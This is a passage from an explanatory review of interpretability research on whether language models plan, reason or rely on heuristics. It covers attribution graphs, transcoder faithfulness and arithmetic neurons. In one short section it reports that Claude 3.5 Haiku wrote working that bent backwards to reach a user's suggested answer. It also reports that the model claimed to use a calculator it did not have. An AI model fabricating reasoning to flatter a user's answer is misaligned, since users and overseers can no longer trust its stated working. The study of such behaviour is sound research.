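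These results cover many more models than the Qwen-3 experiments, but they reveal less about the mechanism. A vector computed from whole questions carries everything that distinguishes questions about eyes from questions about hearts, perhaps including information that directly makes "a" more likely. It might also make the model treat the question as one about the heart and answer it as usual. The experiment shows that information at the end of the question affects both the article and the noun, but not that the model chooses the noun first and uses it to select the article.

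A smaller experiment with Gemma3 27B addresses part of this problem. One question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer began "Now there". Steering at the question mark towards an answer of 1 made the model write "is" in 93 per cent of cases and "1" in 58 per cent. Steering must have changed the number by some route other than agreement with the new verb, presumably by altering the planned answer, because Gemma never wrote "1" when the researchers simply added "is" to the prompt. In the larger Qwen-3 models, by contrast, the number changed only to agree with the verb. But this question was unusually responsive. Across all the test questions, steering produced the intended number in at most 9 per cent of cases.

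### Planning in code

Programs are a natural place to look for longer plans because an early choice often has to suit something several steps later. Nainani and colleagues applied the criterion from their couplet study to short Python exercises with tests for the finished program. They used 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B could solve, but could classify only 24, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In some of the other cases, the supposed target already appeared in the prompt, or suppressing its features turned the output into nonsense.

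In one exercise, the model had to sort pairs, such as a school subject and a mark, by their second value. It wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where the 1 selects the second item because Python counts from zero. A feature that promotes "1" was already active at "sorted". When the researchers suppressed the features for "1" just before the comma, the model closed the bracket instead, so the program sorted by the first value and failed its tests. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was planning to write "1" eight tokens later.

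In another exercise, the model had to give the nth tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. It used the correct formula, n(n + 1)(n + 2) ÷ 6. Suppressing features for the "2" in the formula made it write a faulty rule that added 1 to the previous tetrahedral number.

These two cases are weak evidence of planning. The digits 1 and 2 appear in many programs, and a feature could qualify if the digit was among the ten tokens it promoted most. The researchers acknowledge that some of their features promoted one relevant token and nine that seemed unrelated to the task. In the sorting exercise, the feature for "1" could also represent the instruction to use the second value. Suppressing it would then remove that instruction, and we would expect the model to do a plain sort.

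A more basic problem with the tetrahedral case is that the earliest feature the researchers identified was active at the word "find", in the instruction to "find the nth tetrahedral number". A transformer can't look ahead in its prompt, so the feature could not yet have been a plan for this particular formula, although features active later in the prompt might have been. The paper's appendix also gives the suppressed token as "1", not "2".

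A third exercise is more convincing. The model had to arrange a list of digits to make the largest possible number, so 1, 2 and 3 should give 321. It began with `digits.sort()`. Just before it wrote this, a feature in layer 17 that promotes "sort" was active. When the researchers suppressed features for "sort", the model no longer began with "digits" and instead wrote a program that returned the largest single digit, 3 in this example. "Sort" is a much more specific target than "1", and it didn't appear in the prompt. But the distance is again short, since "sort" comes almost immediately after "digits".

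Nainani and colleagues report that the model switched between planning and improvisation on similar exercises, and even from one token to the next. They found no clear rule for when it used each.

The base version of Gemma-2-2B, which hadn't had the extra training to follow instructions, solved all 11 exercises on which the tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model planned. The base model may be worse at planning, or the exercises that involved planning may simply have been harder.

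The base model also seemed to plan, but sometimes for the wrong thing. On the tetrahedral exercise, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and it wrote an incorrect formula containing the minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct one. On the digits exercise, it planned for "max" and never sorted the list. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice of plan but doesn't create the ability to plan. Hanna and Ameisen's results with Qwen-3 were more mixed. The base models did slightly better than the tuned ones at choosing "an" but much worse at choosing "is".

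### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku can also plan backwards when it writes out its working. Lindsey and colleagues compared three of its written solutions. In one, it needed the square root of 0.64, and the attribution graph shows that it computed this from the square root of 64. In the other two, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. In one of these, it wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have, and apparently guessed the value. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, though it could have missed one.

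In the last solution, the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Haiku still had to multiply the cosine by 5, and it reported the cosine as 0.8, which makes the final answer 4. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and the multiplication by 5 lead to features for dividing 4 by 5, which lead to 0.8. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to report 0.8. When given other suggested answers, Haiku consistently produced working that reached them. In the square-root problem, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

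This is clear evidence of backward planning, because a later answer determines an earlier step. The planning also covers a longer distance than choosing an article does, and it works for more than one target. However, the prompt supplied the target, whereas Haiku apparently came up with "rabbit" and "habit" itself. The graph also doesn't explain why the model used the suggested answer. Lindsey and colleagues describe the example as somewhat artificial, and they had a clear idea of what they were looking for.

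Haiku doesn't always represent a word before writing it, even when the prompt fully determines it. In another experiment, Haiku had to put together the initials of four words to find the hidden word "bomb". Features for the initials each promoted part of the answer, but the model never combined them into an internal representation of the whole word. It began to identify the request as one it should refuse only after it had written the word and started to answer.

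### Predictable text without a plan

Other studies have used probes to predict features of later text. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked models to write stories and trained probes to predict features of the response from the models' activity at the prompt. According to Hanna and Ameisen, Dong, Zhou and colleagues treated successful prediction as evidence of planning.

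Hanna and Ameisen think this standard is too weak. Later text can be predictable even if the model has no goal, as in their example of a model that counts by twos, and a probe may detect information that the model never uses.

They then repeated one of these experiments, giving models the first sentence of a children's story and asking for a second sentence that introduced an animal. The probes had to predict which of the four most common animals would appear, using activity at the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3 8B, the probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first, where 1 is a perfect score. Probes on some of the Qwen-3 models also scored close to 0.6, while those on others stayed below 0.5.

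To test whether the models used this information, the researchers replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The output switched to the other animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases in every model, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

The replacement affected only one token, so the model could still have used information about the animal from earlier in the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen accept that they might need to change several features at once to see a strong effect. But they found little sign that the model chose the words before the animal to fit it. In one story, "a small, curious fox" entered a garage. Many other animals could have been small and curious, so even if the model favoured a fox from the start, it had no need to shape the sentence around one.

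A model could also compute something early because later tokens will need it, without planning a particular word. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) investigated this in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. Nainani and colleagues summarise the results as showing little sign of it in small models and a modest amount in larger ones. Such preparation is hard to identify because information that helps predict the next token often helps with later ones too. In a story about the sea, for example, activity that represents the setting could help predict "waves" now and "boat" later without the model having planned either word.

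Ma and Rui's comparison with ordinary text also bears on planning in prose. When models continued passages from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, the probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than word frequencies.

This is good evidence that models don't routinely store the exact words they will write eight tokens later. It is weaker evidence that they don't plan in prose, because the test averaged over many positions where there may be nothing to plan. A simple probe trained on 1,000 passages could also miss a plan for an uncommon word, or for an idea that could be worded several ways. And a test at a fixed distance of eight tokens would miss a model that had chosen "accountant" just before writing "an".

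## How far the methods can support these conclusions

The evidence for reasoning and planning comes mostly from attribution graphs and from experiments that change features. The evidence for heuristics comes mostly from plotting which numbers each neuron responds to. Each method leaves out much of what the model does, and researchers have to label the rest. Some of the contrast between Claude 3.5 Haiku and the arithmetic models could therefore come from the methods used to study them.

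### Paths that exist only in the graph

The replacement model used to build an attribution graph can produce the same output as the real model through different steps. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a graph may show one feature influencing another through steps that don't exist in the real model. They call this mechanistic unfaithfulness.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can reproduce a network's outputs through a different mechanism. Olah, who co-wrote Anthropic's papers on attribution graphs, trained a transcoder to imitate a tiny network that replaces every number in a list with its absolute value, so that −0.5 becomes 0.5. The network handles each position separately and had memorised nothing. But one list, three 1s followed by zeros, kept reappearing in the training data, and the transcoder learned a feature that recognised this list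 and produced the whole answer to it. Training penalises active features, and one feature for the whole list incurs a smaller penalty than a separate feature for each 1.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a different distortion in cross-layer transcoders, the type Anthropic used on Haiku. The researchers built a small logical network that computes two intermediate results and then combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs but replaced the two-step computation with several one-step paths from input to output.

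The training penalty helps explain this, because it depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. If a feature that writes to one layer starts writing equally strongly to a second, its penalty rises by at most 41 per cent, whereas activating another feature of the same strength would double the total penalty. Extending an early feature therefore often adds less to the penalty than representing an intermediate result in a later one.

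Both distortions would tend to hide reasoning. The one Olah found would make a general procedure look like memorisation, and the other would make two steps look like one. On the Dallas prompt, the direct connection from Dallas to "say Austin" could partly be an artefact of the second distortion, so Haiku may rely on the shortcut less than its graph suggests. The evidence for the Texas step is stronger, because the step appeared despite this distortion and because replacing Texas with California changed the real model's answer.

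A transcoder can differ only so much from the real model, because it has to match the model's activity layer by layer. Olah compares this to sorting a list. Many procedures put a list in the same order, but two that had to agree after every step would probably be the same procedure. He also found that he could largely remove the false feature by training the transcoder to react to small changes in its input as the real network does. He describes these results as very preliminary and says faithfulness is currently his team's main concern about transcoders.

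Ameisen and colleagues tried to measure the problem by making the same changes in the real model and in the replacement. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar in direction (about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Short paths in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones. The graphs are still useful for choosing what to test. When the researchers ablated individual features, the effects on other features had a correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted from the graphs.

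### Steps the graph can't show

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small". The model's antonym features help it get from "small" to "large", apparently by changing what its attention heads attend to. The method holds attention fixed, so its graph can't show this step. Someone who saw only the graph might conclude that the model simply associates the two words. When the researchers replaced the antonym features with synonym features, the model gave a synonym of "small", which confirmed that the antonym features matter. They say the case might count as a counterexample to their method.

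The gap can be larger. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They report that their graphs are "essentially useless" in many cases because the method treats attention as fixed.

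Missing features cause similar problems. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the best transcoder for the smaller 18-layer model. When someone asked Haiku for malware in deliberately garbled text, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

A transcoder can also split a concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

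A model may have a plan even if its graph contains no feature for the planned word. This is why Lindsey and colleagues can't say whether Haiku improvised in the half of the poems where they found no planned words. It also weakens the finding that Gemma-2-2B improvises, which rests on a search for particular features. Replacing all the activity at a position is a better way to look for a plan, because it includes whatever the features leave out. Jacopin did this with small models and found almost no effect at the newline, though a plan could still exist elsewhere.

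### What the one-quarter figure means

Lindsey and colleagues' method gave them satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts. That fraction measures how often the method helped them. We can't infer from it how often Haiku reasons or plans, or that Haiku uses heuristics on the other three-quarters.

The successful cases may still be biased towards orderly mechanisms, because a graph is readable when the computation has a few strong steps but not when it has hundreds of small contributions. Pruning could add to this bias because it removes the parts with the least influence. For one acronym prompt, light pruning left 236 nodes and the default setting left 55. If the model had used a large number of heuristics, pruning might have removed many of them.

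Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their cases are a biased sample and reasonably call them existence proofs. But they also claim that Haiku "routinely" uses intermediate reasoning steps, which a collection of successes can't establish.

They also defend searching without a fixed hypothesis, since it can reveal mechanisms that nobody would have thought to test for. For example, they expected the model to improvise its rhymes but found evidence that it planned them.

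### How a model with no plan could obey an injected word

Experiments that change features in the real model avoid some of these problems, but they often need unnaturally strong changes. To make Haiku give a synonym instead of an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to add the synonym features at six times their normal activity, though the change began to work at about four times. Ameisen and colleagues report that they usually try an intervention at several layers and use the one with the greatest effect, so the effects look larger than they would at a typical layer.

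A strong change can make an unimportant influence decisive. Suppose that a model is improvising a line and is about to choose its last word. "Green" has a score five points below the best candidate. If researchers activate a "green" feature at the newline, attention may carry a trace of it forward, just as the word "green" earlier in the poem would make the model slightly more likely to use it again. Say that this adds one point at normal strength and six points at six times the strength:

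| Strength of "green" feature | "Green" relative to best candidate | Probability of "green" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 0.7% |
| Normal | −4 | 1.8% |
| Six times normal | +1 | 73% |

These numbers are invented, and the probabilities assume only two candidates. But they show that a model could usually write the injected word even if the feature normally had almost no influence.

The injected word could also affect the earlier words in the line, much as a change of topic would. A model that has just read about something green is more likely to mention a meadow, and after "meadow" it is more likely to write "green". The line would then seem to lead up to its ending even though the model never chose the ending in advance. The 70 per cent success rate in the 25 poems is therefore not very strong evidence of planning by itself.

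Something like this happened in Jacopin's small models. They nearly always wrote the injected word, but put it at the start of the line and kept their original rhyme.

Several controls help to distinguish a plan from a strong push:

| Control | Explanation it tests | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Make the same change at other positions | A strong push works anywhere | Haiku responded only at the newline |
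| Suppress a word the model chose itself | The feature normally has no role | Haiku changed its ending and the words before it |
| Boost random features equally | Any large disturbance would do | This didn't help Qwen-3 choose "an" |
| Hold all other features fixed | The feature acts directly on the output | Much of the effect on "an" disappeared |
| Copy real activity from another poem | The effect needs unnatural strength | The rhyme changed at the newline in Gemma-3-27B, but hardly ever in the other models tested |

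The first two controls make a good case for planning in the carrot couplet. If "green" were only a topic, it should have worked at least as well closer to the end of the line. And a general push towards a word can't explain why removing "rabbit", which the model had produced itself, would reorganise the sentence.

Suppressing features with negative values has its own weakness, because it also pushes the model away from the word. Hanna and Ameisen set features to zero, which is a fairer test of what the model normally uses. Ma and Rui avoided exaggerated values by copying activity from a run on another poem, but this also copied that poem's rhyme sound and wording. Running both tests on the carrot couplet would help, because each avoids a weakness of the other.

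### What it takes to match a neuron to a rule

In the heuristics study, Nikankin and colleagues defined their types of heuristic by looking at plots of neurons for patterns that people can recognise. Their automatic matching procedure could therefore find only the kinds of pattern they had already noticed.

The procedure also doesn't show that a neuron computes the rule it matches, because it checks only the problems on which the neuron contributes most. For example, a neuron's contribution might rise and fall smoothly as the answer increases, peaking at every answer ending in 5. The tenth of problems on which it contributes most would be exactly those with answers ending in 5, so it would match that rule perfectly. But it would also respond to answers ending in 4 and 6, and its contribution could depend on a position on a circle, as in the Clock algorithm.

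The 60 per cent threshold for a match is easier to reach by chance for some rules than for others. The range from 150 to 180 covers about 9 per cent of the subtractions in the study, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with it by about 9 per cent, and a 60 per cent match is strong evidence. A rule that the first number is even covers about half of all problems, so an unrelated neuron would reach about 50 per cent by chance, and a 60 per cent match is much weaker evidence.

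Using only correctly answered problems to find the circuit is reasonable if the aim is to explain success, but the circuit could then leave out something that regularly causes errors. The researchers later compared right and wrong answers by looking at heuristic neurons from this circuit, so they would probably have missed a separate source of mistakes. The restriction matters most for Pythia-6.9B, which gets only 4 per cent of subtractions right. The mechanism behind those few answers may not be typical of how it subtracts.

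Anthropic's test of how well its replacement model matched the original has a similar limitation.

The circuit's average faithfulness of 0.96 is based on a ratio of scores. It shows that the circuit keeps the correct answer near the top, but not that it solves 96 per cent of the problems. If the correct answer scored 24 and a wrong answer scored 25, the ratio between them would be 0.96, but the circuit would give the wrong answer.

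Still, removing the neurons that matched a rule mostly hurt performance on the problems that rule covered, which would be surprising if the matches were accidental. The study provides good evidence that these neurons matter for the problems they respond to, but weaker evidence that each one independently applies the rule in its label.

### Whether single neurons are the right unit

Nikankin and colleagues studied neurons only on arithmetic prompts. A neuron that responds to answers from 150 to 180 might do something unrelated in a passage about music. The usual argument for transcoders is that neurons can have unrelated roles like this, but that argument may rest partly on unfair comparisons.

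*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, using a test of subject-verb agreement. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" needs the singular "does", even though the plural "managers" is closer to the verb. The researchers measured how small a circuit could be and still reproduce the model's verb preference on its own, and whether the preference disappeared without that circuit.

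About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both tests, so circuits built from neurons were about as small as circuits built from features. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of an MLP's output vector, which mix the neurons' contributions together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with features.

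Neurons also belong to the real model, so a neuron circuit needs no error terms. But the method still holds attention fixed when it traces influence, and would have the same trouble with the antonym example as an attribution graph. A small circuit can also be hard to understand. Researchers might be able to control a verb with 200 neurons without knowing what most of them represent.

Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, had found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons on their measures of how interpretable the units and graphs were. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison included only neurons above a certain level of activation, and that nobody had tried the full method with ordinary neurons in place of the transcoder. But the main comparison by Arora and colleagues used sparse autoencoders rather than cross-layer transcoders, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

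They also traced the Dallas question in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They found 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. In Haiku, too, inhibiting the "state" features had little effect.

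In most of 50 questions about state capitals, changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital. The Texas step is therefore not just a product of Anthropic's transcoder or of Haiku.

The match is less exact than the six labels suggest. The researchers knew which groups they hoped to find, and they left more than 90 per cent of the influential neurons out of the diagram. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". These two neurons look more like rough cues that happen to help with this question than representations of Dallas and Austin.

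### Why each method tends to find its own kind of object

Researchers usually label transcoder features from passages of text, which is likely to produce concepts that people can name. Nikankin and colleagues instead plotted each neuron's activation on a grid of number pairs, where a stripe or a patch naturally looks like a rule, so they were likely to find patterns in the input.

The same unit could look quite different under the other method. Suppose researchers plotted a Texas feature's activity on a grid with cities down one side and questions about their states along the other. The feature might be active for every Texan city and every question, as we would expect of a general representation. Or it might be strongly active for Dallas and Houston but barely active for El Paso, which would make it look more like a heuristic.

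Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic plotted transcoder features on a grid of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots revealed numerous mistakes in the labels they had first given some of these features from text alone. For example, they had thought that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse on subjects that are less clear-cut than arithmetic. Labels such as "preeclampsia" cannot be checked against a complete grid.

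The plots also showed many features of the kind Nikankin and colleagues had described. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the models add using "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program". Almost no feature represented the full answer until the last layers. But the heuristics depended on one another, since features for rough properties of the input fed into more precise features for the sum. Ameisen and colleagues therefore call the mechanism a "Graph of Heuristics" instead of a bag of heuristics.

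Researchers have found heuristics in arithmetic using transcoders, and a Texas step in a question about Dallas using neurons. This is good evidence that whether they find heuristics or reasoning steps depends largely on the task. It isn't conclusive, because the two studies of each task examined different units but described them in the same way. Both arithmetic studies used grids, and both Dallas studies used descriptions in words.

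Transcoders could also make arithmetic look more fragmented than it is. Olah points out that many separate features can approximate a continuous structure. If Haiku added two numbers by moving smoothly around a circle, a transcoder might divide the movement into features such as "the sum is near 92" and "the sum ends in 5". Ameisen and colleagues accept that their features may not be the simplest way to divide the computation.

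### Comparing both methods on one model and one task

A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same model and the same problems. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark whose many authors include Hanna and Nikankin, provides part of what such a comparison needs. It covers four tasks and five models, and rewards methods that find the important parts of a model precisely and concisely. Arora and colleagues report that their way of estimating influence did better on it than other attribution methods. But a high score shows only that a method has found the important parts, not whether those parts are steps in a procedure or separate heuristics.

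To tell these apart, researchers could trace both the neurons and the transcoder features of an open model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, on sums and two-step questions. They should include problems the model gets wrong, and describe every unit both in words and on a grid. They could then use each description to predict the effect of changes on problems not used to find the units.

The important test would be whether the rules share an intermediate result, such as an estimate of the sum. If changing that estimate changed the answer and all the neurons for different ranges together, those neurons would reflect a single quantity. If researchers could find no such estimate and had to change each neuron separately, a set of independent rules would be the better description.

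For the Dallas question, researchers could replace "Texas" with "California" inside the model for every city it knows is in Texas, including obscure ones, and ask for other facts as well as the capital. If the model has a general representation of the state, the swap should work in nearly all these cases. If it worked only for a few famous cities, "Texas" would be a convenient name for a group of narrower associations.

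OpenAI researchers have proposed avoiding some of these difficulties by training transformers with nearly all their weights set to zero, which leaves far fewer connections to explain. Their paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, argues that circuits found with existing methods may partly reflect the abstractions researchers choose. But *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post that replicates the main results, gives four lines of evidence that the method for extracting circuits from these simpler models can also produce misleading explanations. Researchers would still have to check that the model uses the circuit they find.

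## Whether the same internal parts serve many tasks

A neuron or feature can strongly affect one answer and have no effect on any other. How general a model's cognition is depends partly on how widely it uses its neurons and features, and "general" can mean three different things here.

| Sense of generality | Example with addition |
|---|---|
| Across inputs to one task | The same mechanism adds every pair of numbers, not just some pairs |
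| Across wordings and languages | It works on an equation, a word problem or a line of code |
| Across different tasks | It also helps with something other than sums, such as working out a date |

A model can have one of these kinds of generality without the others. A memorised table of sums up to 99 + 99 would be general across languages if the model could use it in any language, but it would fail on 100 + 100. A perfect procedure for column addition would be general across inputs, but of little use if it ran only after the word "calc".

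Most of the evidence on arithmetic rules and on chaining facts concerns generality across inputs, and it is uneven. OthelloGPT, a small network that predicts moves in a board game, generalizes well across inputs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a test in which Li and colleagues removed from the network's training data every game that began with a particular move, about a quarter of the possible games. The network still predicted legal moves in those games. Rules about a few neighbouring squares apply just as well after an unfamiliar opening, so the network didn't need a single algorithm to do this.

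### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Nikankin and colleagues used bare equations to find their arithmetic heuristics. Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, the same problems written as equations, word problems and Python code. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, then selected those that ranked highly in all three formats.

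The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer and shrank as less important ones were included. The most important neurons therefore tend to be shared across the three formats, while the rest are more specialised.

Llama-3-8B could also add and subtract almost as well as the full model with only a few hundred shared neurons intact in each of its later layers. The researchers replaced the other neurons in those layers with averages and left attention and the earlier layers unchanged. Removing the shared neurons did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons at random.

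Naganna and colleagues then tried to correct the model's mistakes. They took problems that the model solved as code or as a word problem but got wrong as an equation, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activity of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of the failed multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that the formats use the same circuit, and that failures mostly occur when its neurons are in the wrong state.

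The repairs are weaker evidence for this than they appear from the percentages. The two runs contained the same pair of numbers, so the copied activity may have carried the finished answer. Probes could read the answer from layer 19 onwards in all three formats, and the researchers copied activity from layers before and after that point. The result shows that the end of the network uses these neurons in the same way whatever the format, but doesn't establish that the network works out the answer in the same way. Copying activity only from the layers before 19 would be a better test.

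The neurons' apparent roles also varied between formats. When the researchers matched neurons to types of heuristic separately for each format, only 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of types in all three. This measure is strict because a neuron can match several types, and a single difference counts as a mismatch. By a more lenient measure, about three-quarters of a neuron's types were the same in any two formats.

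Shared neurons don't guarantee similar performance either. The table shows how often each model correctly answered the same 2,520 multiplications.

| Model | Equation | Python code | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21% | 73% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65% | 90% | 49% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 97% | 65% |

The smallest model could do most of these multiplications but failed on many when they appeared as plain equations. This may be partly because of how the numbers reach the neurons that combine them. Naganna and colleagues cite a finding by Mamidanna and colleagues that a small set of attention connections carries the numbers to the last position in simple prompts but is not enough for word problems or code. The later part of the mechanism may therefore be fairly general while the earlier part depends on the wording. A model's score on equations is poor evidence of how it will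 do on word problems, and vice versa.

### One question in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three attribution graphs looked very similar. Each contained features for finding an opposite, for the word "small", and for the language of the prompt.

The groups that seemed common to all three languages contained 27 features. Twenty of these were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. The model therefore represents the question in much the same way in each language, though individual features matter more in some languages than in others.

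The researchers changed each part of the computation separately:

| Part replaced | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Features for finding a synonym | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Word | Features for heat in place of size | An opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Features for a different language | The same kind of answer in the new language |

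The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. If Haiku had learned a separate set of opposites for each language, we would have no reason to expect English features to produce a sensible French or Chinese answer. The synonym swap needed unnaturally strong changes, so the experiment is better evidence of what the shared mechanism can do than of how strongly the model normally relies on it.

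A broader test suggests that "small" isn't a special case. Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on a wide range of subjects, together with French and Chinese translations, and measured the overlap between the features active on each pair:

overlap = features active on both versions ÷ features active on either version

In the first and last layers, most features were specific to one language. Translations of the same paragraph shared many more features in the middle layers, and more than unrelated paragraphs did. Haiku's features overlapped more across languages than those of the smaller 18-layer model, especially for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. This test doesn't depend on a few carefully chosen prompts, but it measures only which features are active, not whether the model uses them.

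Although Haiku shares features across languages, Lindsey and colleagues describe English as its default output. The model's features for "large" often connect more directly to the English word than to translations of it, which depend more on additional features for the language. Sharing internal parts can also cause problems, which may partly explain why Qwen-3 had trouble choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la".

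### An addition feature outside arithmetic

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in text that contained no sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, one observation began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that the new one would end at minute 45. In a table of accounts, a cost of about $26,900 was due to rise by about $9,000, to a figure beginning with 35.

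The feature was also active in academic citations. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. The journal has published one volume a year since 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1959 + 36 = 1995. The attribution graph contained five features that the researchers recognised from simple sums, along with features for journals that started around 1960 or in a year ending in 0.

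Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18. If the model had simply memorised the citation, changing an addition feature should not have produced a year ending in 8.

This is good evidence of generality across tasks, because the citation contains no request for a sum. But the feature covers only one pair of final digits, much like a single entry in an addition table, so a narrow heuristic can have many uses. Lindsey and colleagues leave to future work how the model recognises that it should add and how it finds the right numbers.

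Haiku's features for simple addition can also supply a step in a longer calculation. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly continues with 27. In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting "9", as they would if that were the whole problem, but they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help determine which of these effects is stronger. The researchers say the graph suggests a general strategy in which the same addition features contribute to many different calculations.

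### What addition and subtraction have in common

Reuse has limits even within arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operator in Llama3-8B were unique to that operator. The four basic operations are closely related (subtraction undoes addition, and multiplication is repeated addition), so we might expect a model with a unified understanding of arithmetic to handle them with mostly the same parts.

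However, the figure also means that more than half of the important neurons for each operator matter for at least one other operator. Some sharing would be useful even if the model used a completely different method for each operator, because a neuron that promotes answers from 150 to 180 can help with a sum or a subtraction, and one that responds to an even first number can help with almost any calculation.

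Separate neurons don't rule out a common method either. A model might represent numbers on the same helix for addition and subtraction but use different neurons to move forwards and backwards along it. The 45 per cent figure is evidence against a single circuit for all arithmetic, but researchers would have to trace how the neurons interact to find out how similar the methods are.

### Why a model may learn to plan one task at a time

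Hanna and Ameisen reach a similar conclusion about planning, which doesn't seem to rely on a single mechanism. The Qwen-3 models they studied could choose "an" to suit a later noun but did little to plan a line of verse around its rhyme. If one mechanism handled both, learning to plan for articles should have taught the models much of what they needed to plan couplets.

The successful cases share a pattern in which features for a later word activate others that prepare for it, but the preparation differs from task to task. Choosing between "a" and "an" depends only on how the noun begins, while leading up to a rhyme requires a whole phrase that makes sense. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire these abilities piecemeal.

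Their explanation starts with training. In ordinary pre-training, the model predicts each token of existing text, and training changes its weights to reduce the errors. A common task contributes more errors than a rare one, so training favors learning it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in a certain amount of text, anticipating the noun would improve 1,000 predictions of "an", while planning whole lines would improve only 10 predictions in couplets. If each improvement were the same size, learning to choose articles would reduce the total error 100 times as much. A model with limited capacity might therefore learn the first kind of planning and not the second.

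Pre-training also limits the consequences of failing to plan. If the model predicts "a" where the text has "an", it is penalized for that token, but its next prediction still starts from the correct "an". This method is called teacher forcing, and Hanna and Ameisen cite Bachmann and Nagarajan's suggestion that it reduces the pressure to plan. When a model generates its own text, a wrong article stays in place, so the model may write "a accountant" or have to choose a different noun.

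In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and training rewards the good ones. An early choice that leads to a bad ending can lower the reward for the whole response. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained this way may face more pressure to plan.

This is plausible but still a hypothesis. The reward would have to depend on something that planning improves, and even then the model might learn to write out a plan instead of forming one internally. It might also learn separate plans for the tasks that earned rewards. Researchers could test this by comparing a model before and after such training, including on planning tasks that the training didn't cover.

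### A shared format for intermediate results

Different mechanisms could still exchange results in a common format. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Anthropic's Claude models have such a format. They report that the models keep a small set of concepts in a form the models can put into words, and that many later processes can use these concepts.

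The idea comes from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in which the brain makes selected information available to many specialised processes. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the comparison with the brain and note that Anthropic's report changed during their exchanges, partly in response to their questions.

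To find these concepts, Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the residual stream affects the network's final vectors at that position and later ones, then averaged the effects over 1,000 varied prompts. The result is a matrix, J, which they use to score every word in the vocabulary:

word scores = W × normalised(J × h)

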